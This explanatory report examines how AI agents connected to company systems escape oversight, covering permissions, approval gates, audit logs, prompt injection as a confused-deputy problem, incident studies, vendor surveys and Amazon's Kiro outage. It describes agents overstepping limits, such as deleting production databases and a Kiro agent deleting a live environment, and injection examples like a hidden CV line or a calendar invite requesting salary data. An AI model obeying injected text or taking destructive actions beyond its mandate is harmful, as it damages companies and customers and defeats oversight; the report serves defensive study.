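# Where Oversight Fails When AI Agents Are Connected to Company Systems

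## How companies connect AI agents to their systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other programs. Companies use agents to answer customers, correct records, change code and move money. Someone first has to connect the agent to the company's systems by giving it a login, choosing which operations it can call and deciding which actions need a person's approval. The integrator is whoever does this work, which may be a consultancy, a vendor's engineers, an internal team or one employee using a low-code builder (a product for assembling software from menus and forms). The deploying company is the organisation whose systems the agent acts in.

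When a company connects an ordinary program to its systems, an engineer can read the source code, list the operations the program will request and grant exactly those. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, counts working from a loosely stated goal among the features that set agents apart. The model chooses the steps toward that goal as it goes, so reading the agent's code shows which operations are available to it but not which ones it will use. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, concludes in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* that the integrator has to assume an agent "can do anything within its granted entitlements".

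### The path of one action

Suppose an online retailer gives its support staff an agent for complaints about orders. The agent reads orders and customer emails, issues refunds and sends replies. It has written instructions to refund no more than the customer paid and to pass any refund above $200 to a supervisor. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, and the following happens.

1. A support employee asks the agent to deal with the email.
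2. The model picks a tool, meaning a function that the agent can call. It calls "read email" and "read order" first, and on the strength of the results it proposes a call to "issue refund", with the order number and the amount.
3. The program around the model sends this call to the payment system together with an access token, a string that proves to a system that its holder may act, often without a further login.
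4. The payment system checks the token's scope, the list of operations and data that the token allows.
5. The refund runs.
6. The payment system writes a log entry and returns the result. The model then drafts a reply to the customer, and that call travels the same path through the mail system.

The model's part ends at step 2, when it has produced only a piece of structured text. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, and a tool executes it and changes something outside the model only after separate checks have validated it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the line between the model's decision and the resulting event the "execution boundary" and argues that enforcement is possible only there.

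Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard, and the project's main software kits reached nearly half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Under MCP, a server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The agent's client program fetches the list, the model chooses from it, and the client sends the call. MCP standardises how the programs communicate but leaves most of the control over that communication to whoever builds and connects them.

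### Five decisions on the path

The retailer makes five decisions when it connects the agent: whose identity it uses, which tools it has, which actions need approval, what gets logged, and who can stop it. The choice of identity takes effect at step 3. The agent can use a service account, which is a login that belongs to software rather than a person, or delegated access, which gives it the permissions of the person using it. The payment company Stripe supports both. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation describes a sign-in through OAuth, a protocol that lets a person grant a program access without sharing a password, and a separate agent key for software that needs "independent, persistent access". With delegated access, the retailer's agent can refund whatever this support employee can, while a service account lets it refund whatever the account allows, no matter which employee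 is asking.

Choosing an agent's identity includes setting its scope, which can be very wide. An ordinary Stripe secret key allows every action in the account, including payouts. For agents, Stripe's *Restricted API keys* instead recommends a key on which the integrator sets None, Read or Write for each type of data. Each setting starts at None, and a call outside the settings returns an error. This is one way to apply least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs.

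The refund agent, however, holds tokens for the mailbox, the order database and the payment system, and limiting each token's scope does little to show what the agent can do with all three. Its effective permissions are everything it can do with all its roles, tokens and logins combined. When several restrictions apply to a single login, it can do only what all of them allow. As AWS explains, a role with broad permissions can only read when it is used in a read-only session. Permissions from separate logins add up, so an agent that can read any order and send mail to any address can send a stranger somebody else's order history, although neither token alone permits this.

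The integrator also decides which tools the agent can use, and the tools' names can mislead. Stripe's MCP server has a single general tool for writing data, which handles both refunds and subscription cancellations, so an integrator who sees "write" on a list learns little about what the agent can change. Vendors also sell connectors, which are packaged links between an agent and another system. Each connector has its own stored login, so an integrator who adds one may be choosing both the agent's tools and the identity it uses with a single click.

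The integrator can place an approval gate between steps 4 and 5, so that an action cannot run until a person approves it. In the current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so a product that never asks for approval can still conform. Stripe adds its own gate for users who connect an agent with their own login. A person must confirm on Stripe's side before the agent can create a refund, whatever the agent application's approval setting.

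The log entry at step 6 also depends on the implementers, because MCP leaves the design of audit logs to them. An audit log is a protected record of who or what did which action, when and for whom. For the kettle purchase, it would have to name the employee, the agent, the order, the amount and anyone who approved it. The NSA reports that many implementers log nothing or only minimal operating data.

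Finally, someone needs to be able to stop the agent. At Stripe, an administrator can revoke another user's agent sessions, and sessions started through OAuth end automatically after 14 days. But revocation covers only the account and environment the administrator is viewing, so connections to other accounts stay active. The retailer has a larger version of this problem, because revoking the payment token stops the refunds, but the agent keeps reading email and sending replies until someone also revokes the tokens for those tasks.

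### Who controls what

Five parties have a hand in these decisions.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How reliably the model follows instructions and resists hostile text |
| Platform vendor | The company that sells the agent builder and its connectors | The default settings, and which approval, logging and stop functions exist |
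| Integrator | Whoever connected the agent to mail, orders and payments | Identity, tools, approval gates and logs, within what the platform offers |
| Deploying company | The retailer | Which logins it hands out, the rules inside its own systems, and whether the agent runs |
| User | The support employee | The request, and often the click on an approval prompt |

In practice, responsibility is less clearly divided. On a programmer's own machine, AWS notes, the programmer chooses which credentials the agent uses, and often picks an administrator login that already works. When the agent runs on hosted infrastructure, the company's configuration sets its role. If Amazon also operates the MCP server, Amazon maintains and patches it, but the customer still writes the permission policies. Industry bodies divide responsibility in other ways. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and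 Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from five parties: cloud provider, model provider, orchestration provider, application provider and customer. A consultancy that only connects purchased components has no obvious place among them. Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes how, after a failure, the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to its customer, and the application team cites the limits of the model.

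The table doesn't include the customer with the cracked kettle. Customers have no login and no authority over the agent, but they write some of the model's input.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in an email, file or web page that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by passing data separately from commands. David C thinks it quite possible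 that language models will never have an equivalent fix. For the retailer, the risk is that the agent acts on a sentence in an email that reads like a refund policy.

The email can cause damage because the agent has authority that the email's writer lacks. Computer scientists call a trusted program a confused deputy when it is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the term and described an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler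 had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, since it had been correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. He wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for which file. He preferred to solve this with a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would then have needed to supply a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

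A conventional deputy can be repaired along these lines. David C doubts that a language model can be, and calls it "inherently confusable". The article cites a design rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The retailer wanted its agent to read customers' emails and pay refunds, but customers can only request refunds, so a strict application of the rule would remove the agent's refund tool as soon as it opened a customer's email. If the retailer keeps the design, it accepts some risk of injection and has to limit the damage in other ways. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and advises against using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

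### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction such as "Pass any refund above $200 to a supervisor" is text that the model reads along with everything else, and the model will usually follow it. An enforced limit is a rule that another system applies when the agent tries to act. For example, the payment system refuses or holds a $300 refund whatever text the model has produced. A company can likewise put "never delete data" in the prompt as an instruction, or enforce it by giving the agent a token without permission to delete.

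*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three language models on 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent $5,000 refund. With no guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 per cent of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools by name and prohibited all others, the rate fell to 4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a proxy, a program between the model and the tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list and checked each call again, the rate was zero for all three models.

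These percentages cannot be assumed to hold for other agents. All three models are small and well behind the current leaders, and the main test forced them to pick a tool. In a further run, Uppala let them decline, using requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Given only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 13 per cent. Good instructions can also help a lot. *Subjects, Not Authors* mentions an evaluation in which the system prompt and surrounding software cut a model's measured propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But such measures only make unwanted actions less frequent, and the rate changes with the model and the wording. Uppala's rate of zero would hold for any model, because the design blocks every call to a forbidden tool.

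Removing tools does not, however, restrict how an agent uses the tools it needs. The retailer's agent needs "issue refund", so its limit has to apply to the content of the call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that ordinary language is too vague to serve as an access policy, and that someone has to translate it into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and conditions for approval. Payment systems can already enforce some of this. The rules described in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* can hold or block a refund based on its amount, whether a person or an agent key requested it, and how many requests came within a given period. Refunds requested with an agent key need approval by default, although an administrator can edit or delete that rule.

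A system can enforce a limit only on the basis of the information it receives. Since July 2026, MCP messages sent over the web have carried the tool's name in a header, where a gateway (a checkpoint on the network) can read it and block the call. But Stripe's general writing tool can both issue refunds and create invoices, so a gateway that reads only the tool's name cannot tell which one the agent is requesting. The payment system can tell them apart, and it can hold any refund above $200. It will still refund $190 for a kettle that arrived intact, unless someone first checks the claim against the order.

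## What incident records and surveys show

Nobody has measured how often connected agents pay refunds they should not pay or delete databases they should leave alone. The available evidence comes from collections of publicly reported incidents, which show how agents cause harm, and from surveys, which show what companies think of their own controls.

### Damage without an attacker

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data security company Cyera, started from 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026. Its sources included the security press, community forums, OECD trackers and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Halamish and Tokarev judged 344 incidents relevant to companies. Among these, they counted 188 in which an AI system harmed a company's production systems (the live systems it runs on)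 and no attacker was involved.

Cyera used a series of Claude Opus 4.7 prompts to clean and group the records, and people then reviewed the results. Halamish and Tokarev do not report how often the reviewers overruled the model, so its error rate is unknown. Some of the underlying evidence is also thin. One case comes from a user's complaint on the code-hosting site GitHub. The user had asked a coding agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, but the agent moved almost the whole balance, about 1,446 USDT (a token pegged to the dollar), into another trading account.

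In the largest group, 65 cases, an agent deleted databases, files, cloud resources or the history of a software project. In one case, a coding agent destroyed the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software vendor. Almost all of these agents could run commands or change a code repository, and nothing required them to ask before running a destructive command. Halamish and Tokarev conclude that requiring approval for irreversible actions would prevent most of these deletions.

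However, the study's numbers are inconsistent. It sorts the 188 incidents into 59 cases of weak or bypassed access controls, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218. The study may count some incidents twice, since an agent that bypasses a restriction may then delete something, or the categories may include some of the other 156 company incidents. Halamish and Tokarev give neither explanation. They later list 18 cases in a data category that had 22 earlier, and their text and chart divide the real-world damage differently.

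| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of data or code | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

These discrepancies don't change the main finding, because deletions make up 47 per cent of the damage in the text and 50 per cent in the chart. The figure for financial harm is unusable, since one version is almost double the other. The study also defines agents loosely. Its examples include robotaxis that stopped in traffic and customer records that a retailer's chatbot service had left in a publicly accessible database, and neither case involved a language model misusing a company's tools.

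### Other incident collections

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University did a stricter check in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They collected 253 reports from 2025 and 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account of the failure. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after correcting a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

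Further exclusions left 72 incidents that had caused harm outside a test or demonstration. Of these, 62 involved no attacker. The most common harm was data loss (32 cases), and the most frequent causes were an action on the wrong target (23) and authority with no limit or confirmation step (21). Language models assigned these labels too, but one of the researchers checked 30 incidents from the wider set and agreed with the labels on all of them.

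Prompt injection accounted for only two of the 72 reports of actual harm, but for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. It may be more common in practice than two cases suggest, because a company notices a missing database but may never learn that an agent sent a file to a stranger. Halamish and Tokarev likewise expect that their collection undercounts failures that leave no trace, and say that it favours incidents dramatic enough for someone to report.

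*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events and found 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. In all three collections, agents do a lot of damage without an attacker, but this is weaker evidence than three separate samples would give, because the collections draw on the same pool of public reports.

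Records of agent incidents are incomplete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), compared the AI Incident Database, which has 1,505 records, with a similar catalogue called AIAAIC, which has 2,249. The first had 16 incidents with "agent" in the title and the second had 20, but only six appeared in both. The paper also found that incident reports rarely document what an agent could do or which actions needed approval.

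In the registry that Kumar and colleagues built, the sources for 390 of the 487 records contain no information on whether a control worked, and the level of tool access is unknown for every record. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know which of the integrator's decisions failed.

Their data can easily mislead readers about how well approval gates prevent harm, because differences in harm rates mostly reflect how each event became public. Among the incidents where a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 54 per cent of those with fully autonomous systems and in 8 per cent of those where a person had to approve actions. However, 23 of the 25 approval-gated records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone, whereas more than half of the records for fully autonomous systems describe events in actual use.

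### The missing denominator

To calculate a failure rate, the retailer from the earlier example would divide the number of wrong refunds by the total number of refunds its agent issued. Public records include an unknown share of the wrong refunds and don't show the total. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that none of their counts is an estimate of how common failures are or how well controls work. They note that a bad action seldom becomes public when a control stops it.

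The same problem affects trends. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December onwards, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. Wang, Alam and colleagues counted 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Wider permissions may well have contributed to these increases, but so did growth in the number of people using agents. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the number of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. Incidents could have risen this fast even if the risk of each action stayed the same or fell.

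Anthropic's study comes closest to providing a total against which incidents can be compared. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. In the sample, 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible.

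Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, so coding agents would appear often in any list of incidents even if their actions were no riskier than other agents'. The two sets of figures can't simply be divided to get an incident rate, because Anthropic counted calls to its own models and did not count how many went wrong. Claude assigned the categories. Anthropic could not see every control in its customers' systems or always tell a real action from a simulated one.

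Academic work on deployed agents has not filled the gap. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents. It covers how teams build and evaluate agents but does not measure how often those agents fail.

### What companies report about themselves

Surveys can reach incidents that companies never made public. Most of the recent ones, however, come from firms that sell a remedy.

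The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 71 per cent were at organisations headquartered in North America. Of all respondents, 65 per cent said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, with 29 per cent reporting a measurable impact and 36 per cent a near miss.

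TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* misreports the 29 per cent of respondents who had seen an impact as a share of the 65 per cent who had seen agents act out of scope. That would mean only 19 per cent of all respondents had seen an impact. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) makes clear that the 29 per cent is a share of the whole sample.

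A larger survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 per cent now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and that 62 per cent had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) identifies the survey as Illumio's, a security vendor whose products divide networks into separate zones. The headline finding is that 76 per cent had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign within a year. The most common, reported by 35 per cent, was a recommendation that would have created a risk if someone had followed it, and only 24 per cent reported an unauthorised action.

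Other headline rates vary just as widely. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of organisations had an agent-related security incident in the past 12 months. Pogorelec's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) cites a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, in which "agent insider risk" appeared at 95 per cent of companies. These percentages do not measure the same thing, because an incident, a warning sign and a risk are different. They are also shares of companies rather than of agents or actions, so a company with one mishap in a million calls counts the same as one with a mishap every day.

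The survey's sponsor had something to sell, so it had an interest in which questions the survey asked and which results led the announcement, although that does not make the answers false. Even if EMA had chosen its 202 respondents at random, chance alone could have moved the 65 per cent figure by about seven points in either direction.

Two answers from the same respondents are more informative, because any bias in who took part affects both. If 94 per cent are confident that their agents have no excess access and 33 per cent apply least privilege to new agents, subtraction shows that at least 61 per cent are confident without applying it. The table applies the same subtraction to the Illumio survey and to one by Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365.

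| Survey | What respondents believe | What they do or can do | Minimum share with the belief but not the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence | 94% are very or somewhat confident that agents have no more access than needed | 33% give new agents only the access their task needs | 61% |
| Illumio | 84% claim visibility into how AI reaches data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action | 35% |
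| Syskit | 83% say they know exactly who can access sensitive data | 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour | 79% |

Some of these gaps are not contradictions. In the EMA survey, 38 per cent said they grant broad standing access and review it periodically. Some of them may rely on the review to remove access the agent does not need, but the agent keeps that access until then. In the Illumio survey, a company may know that its agent can reach the payment system without being able to list the refunds the agent made. Syskit's one-hour limit is demanding, but 55 per cent of its respondents would need a day or longer.

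Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) draws on a Censuswide survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. In the survey, 91 per cent were confident that AI would show users only content they are authorised to see, but 58 per cent said that confidential content was accessible to departments that should not see it. Both can be true, because an AI tool that applies permissions correctly will still show confidential content to anyone who was given access by mistake.

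A review of permissions before deployment could find such mistakes. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 43 per cent of the organisations surveyed had completed a thorough review, while the rest had done a partial one or none. Only 22 per cent had a formal policy on what agents may access. Nine in ten said they had experienced or suspected a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years. That figure needs more caution, because 39 per cent had confirmed an incident and the question was about Microsoft 365 in general rather than agents.

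A company with a complete record of its agent's actions can work out its own failure rate without a survey. The retailer, for example, could count the refunds, check a sample against the orders and estimate how many were wrong. In the EMA survey, 46 per cent of respondents could not easily produce such a record for a single agent over the previous 30 days.

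## Whose permissions the agent uses

The login behind the refund agent's access token determines most of what the agent can do and whether the payment system can identify the person who made the request.

Many companies use several kinds of login at once. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals from January 2026. Of the respondents, 52 per cent said their organisations used application or workload identities, which are logins for running programs. Shared or generic service accounts were used at 43 per cent of organisations, dedicated agent identities at 36 per cent and human users' identities at 31 per cent, while 12 per cent of respondents did not know. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

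### Three kinds of login

With delegated access, a support clerk signs in to the order system and authorizes the agent to act for them. The sign-in service issues a token linked to the clerk and limited to certain scopes, such as reading orders. On each call, the order system checks that the token is valid, that its scopes cover the operation and that the clerk has access to the order. If the clerk may see 200 orders, the agent can read those 200.

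The order system has no information about why a call arrived. It receives the same token whether the clerk wanted the call, the model misunderstood the clerk, or a sentence in a customer's email prompted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a scope such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or the permitted content. Delegated access fails when the person has more access than the task needs, because the agent can use everything that the scopes allow. Delegated access can also make the agent's actions look like the person's. In Baron's survey, 32 per cent could distinguish the two "very clearly". The survey's summary says the other 68 per cent could not clearly do so, which overstates the result, since some may have been able to distinguish them fairly well.

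To set up a shared service account, the integrator creates the account, gives it a role and stores its key where the agent's program can use it. Other programs use the same account. The order system checks that the key is genuine and that the role covers the operation. It cannot identify which program made the call, and it does not check the clerk's own permissions.

When the agent shares an account with other programs, a clerk who cannot open a customer's order directly can ask the agent to open it. This makes the agent a confused deputy even if nobody sends it a hostile email. Sharing also tends to widen the account's role, which has to cover every program's needs. If the retailer disables the account to stop the agent, it stops the other programs too.

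The third option is to give each agent its own identity and account. Cloud platforms can verify the running program and give it a short-lived credential. The order system can then confirm which agent is calling, and the retailer can fit the role to that agent's job and switch it off separately. But the agent's call still doesn't identify the clerk who made the request. If the clerks have different permissions, the agent's role has to include all of those permissions, so each clerk can again reach what the others can.

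Integrators can combine an agent's own identity with delegated access. Token exchange, a published internet standard, lets a service trade a user's token for a new one that can name both the user and the program acting for them. The order system can then check the permissions of both.

### The overlap rule

An agent should have only the permissions that the user, the agent and the task have in common:

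P_effective = P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task

Each P is a set of permissions, such as "read order 1042" or "refund order 1042 up to $60", and ∩ means only the permissions in both sets. P_effective is what the agent can do while it handles this request.

The complaint about the kettle concerns one order. Suppose the clerk is allowed to see 200 orders, while the agent's account, which serves the whole support department, can read all 50,000.

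| Permissions that apply | Orders the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Agent's account only | 50,000 |
| Clerk and agent | 200 |
| Clerk, agent and task | 1 |

Without the overlap, the clerk can reach 49,800 orders through the agent that they could not open themselves.

The agent's own permissions matter too. The clerk may be allowed to cancel orders and change delivery addresses, but a refund agent needs neither permission, so the retailer leaves both out of the agent's role. The task's permissions protect the clerk's other 199 orders if a customer's email contains an instruction to read them.

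Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case involving a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The task allows the assistant only to read that week's calendar, so a check outside the model refuses both the call to the personnel system and the email, whether or not the invitation is recognised as hostile.

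The check has to get the clerk's identity from a source the model cannot change, such as the signed-in session. If the model fills in the clerk's name as part of the call, injected text could lead it to fill in a supervisor's name instead.

The company's access systems already record the user's and agent's permissions, but the task often exists only as a sentence. Surapani and colleagues suggest turning it into an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time window, and of how far the agent may pass on its authority. For the kettle, the retailer's complaint system could fill in the order number and price. A request to "sort out this customer's problem" is harder to translate. A language model could draft the envelope, but it would then be helping to write its own limits, and a manipulated request could make them too generous. Approved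 templates for common tasks avoid this problem but are less flexible. They suit refunds well, because most refunds need the same few permissions.

### Permissions that people never use

The overlap gives little protection when the user's own permissions are too broad. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) analysed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions, and found that people used 4 per cent of their permissions in 90 days. They accessed 9 per cent of the sensitive data available to them, and 31 per cent of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. Oso sells permission controls for agents. Oso did the research with Cyera, the company behind *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, according to Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026).

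For the 4 per cent figure, Oso counts a permission as one action on one type of resource, so a clerk who may read 500 orders and opens one has fully used that permission. Many of the unused permissions seem to belong to people who rarely use the application. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* reports that only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications, and that those who do use 17 per cent of the permissions available to them. The 17 per cent figure is probably the better guide to what an agent inherits, because people are more likely to connect agents to software they use. The agent would then receive about six permissions for every one the person uses.

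Some permissions that go unused for 90 days are still necessary. An accountant may close the books only once a year, and a supervisor may rarely need to reverse a disputed payment. But an agent that sorts the supervisor's email doesn't need permission to reverse payments.

Oso says in its announcement that agents will turn this dormant access into a security crisis. The study measured only how people use permissions, so it cannot show how often agents would use the permissions they inherit. The concern is still reasonable. A person may never delete a project because they have no reason to or don't know that they can, but an agent looking for a way to complete its task may find the delete function among its tools and try it. In Baron's survey, 74 per cent agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, and 52 per cent said that agents at least sometimes inherit access intended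 for a person or another system.

In an example from Oso, each member of a 200-person customer team can open all 50,000 customer records, but the whole team opens only 4,000 of them in 90 days. If each of the retailer's clerks could likewise open all 50,000 orders, the overlap between the clerk's permissions and the agent's would include every order. The retailer would have to reduce the clerks' access or define the task more narrowly for the rule to protect anything.

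### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an agent working with an engineer's permissions disrupted a service at AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report on the outage, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

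According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Employees also described a second outage involving another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

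In a published reply, Amazon blamed user error and a misconfigured role. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through a manual action. It also said that the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times, as The Decoder also reports, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action. AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and trained its staff.

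The two accounts conflict on some facts. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give a duration in its published reply to compare with the 13 hours. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute over it is only about where it happened.

Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts of what caused the December outage are largely compatible. As Amazon says, the engineer's role made the deletion possible, and it would have let a person or an ordinary script do the same. But the role does not explain why anyone would delete the environment to solve the problem. The newspaper's sources say Kiro chose to delete it, and Amazon does not deny this in its published reply. An engineer with the same role might have chosen a smaller repair, so Amazon's further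 claim that the involvement of AI was a coincidence is hard to accept.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about blame. Amazon blames the person who had or configured the permissions, while the senior employee criticises the decision to let an agent work unattended. It is also unclear whether agents make such mistakes more often than engineers do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, but neither side has published error rates.

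Kiro had all the engineer's permissions, which were too broad because the role was misconfigured. If AWS had given Kiro its own identity without permission to delete production environments, and had enforced the overlap rule, the deletion would have failed despite the misconfigured role. Peer review could also have caught it if the reviewer had understood what Kiro was about to do.

How a company labels the cause of an incident also affects what others can learn from it. Fortune (2026) describes a similar dispute over later outages at Amazon. The company said that only one of the outages involved AI and attributed that one to user error. Internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. If a company records such outages only as access-control errors,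 anyone who later counts its AI incidents will miss them.

### Where the person disappears

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for agent permissions and apply them to three reference configurations. In the first, a company runs MCP servers that accept OAuth tokens from its own sign-in service. In the second, a company uses Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform on which each agent runs under an AWS role. In the third, one company's agent passes part of a task to another company's agent, and the two companies share no sign-in service, policy vocabulary or logs.

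| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Agents of two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call can be traced to a verified chain of people and programs | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Delegated authority has explicit limits | Substantial | Partial | None |
| No step passes on more authority than it received | None | None | None |
| The task limits what the agent can learn by combining permitted data | None | None | None |
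| Authority ends with the task or when someone revokes it | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| An independent control can refuse or change each call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Tamper-resistant records lead back to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |

The ratings in the first two columns are based on specifications and platform documentation. The researchers constructed the third configuration themselves because they found no documented example. None of the three is an audited deployment, so the table compares designs and does not measure how often they fail.

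The identity of the person behind a request is lost at a different point in each design. On Bedrock this happens at the start, because the agent takes on its role and AWS checks the role's permissions, not the clerk's. The platform is rated "substantial" on the first requirement because every call can be traced to the role. When one Bedrock agent calls another, the second also works with permissions granted to the role, not with a narrower version of what the clerk delegated. An integrator could send the clerk's name along as data, but the integrator's own code would then have to enforce the clerk's limits.

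For MCP with OAuth, Surapani and colleagues write that the token does not carry the human sponsor's identity. This seems too strong for the first step, where the client connects to the server, because the server can usually work out who signed in to approve the token. It fits the next step better, where the server calls the order database with its own login. MCP's authorisation rules cover only the connection between client and server, so the clerk's identity may be lost at that point. Between two companies, each side verifies only the program that contacts it, and neither can check the whole chain back to the person.

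Of the permissions in the overlap rule, Bedrock enforces the agent's, and MCP with OAuth can enforce some of the user's. Neither design represents the task. Surapani and colleagues attribute the gaps the two designs share to this omission, because the components pass each other a credential without a description of the task.

They advise companies with a single agent, fixed tools and no outside partners to start with traceability, enforcement and audit records, and to add the other requirements as the deployment grows. This would be risky for the retailer, because its deployment is simple by their definition but a clerk could still use it to reach 50,000 orders, with every call traceable and permitted. A company whose agent serves people with different permissions also needs explicit delegation that narrows the agent's permissions from the start.

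### Agents that run with nobody present

Suppose the retailer runs its agent at two in the morning to clear the evening's complaints. No clerk is signed in, so there is no obvious set of user permissions to apply. If the retailer treats that set as empty, the overlap is also empty and the agent cannot do anything. If the retailer leaves user permissions out of the rule and sets no limits for the task, the agent can read all 50,000 orders.

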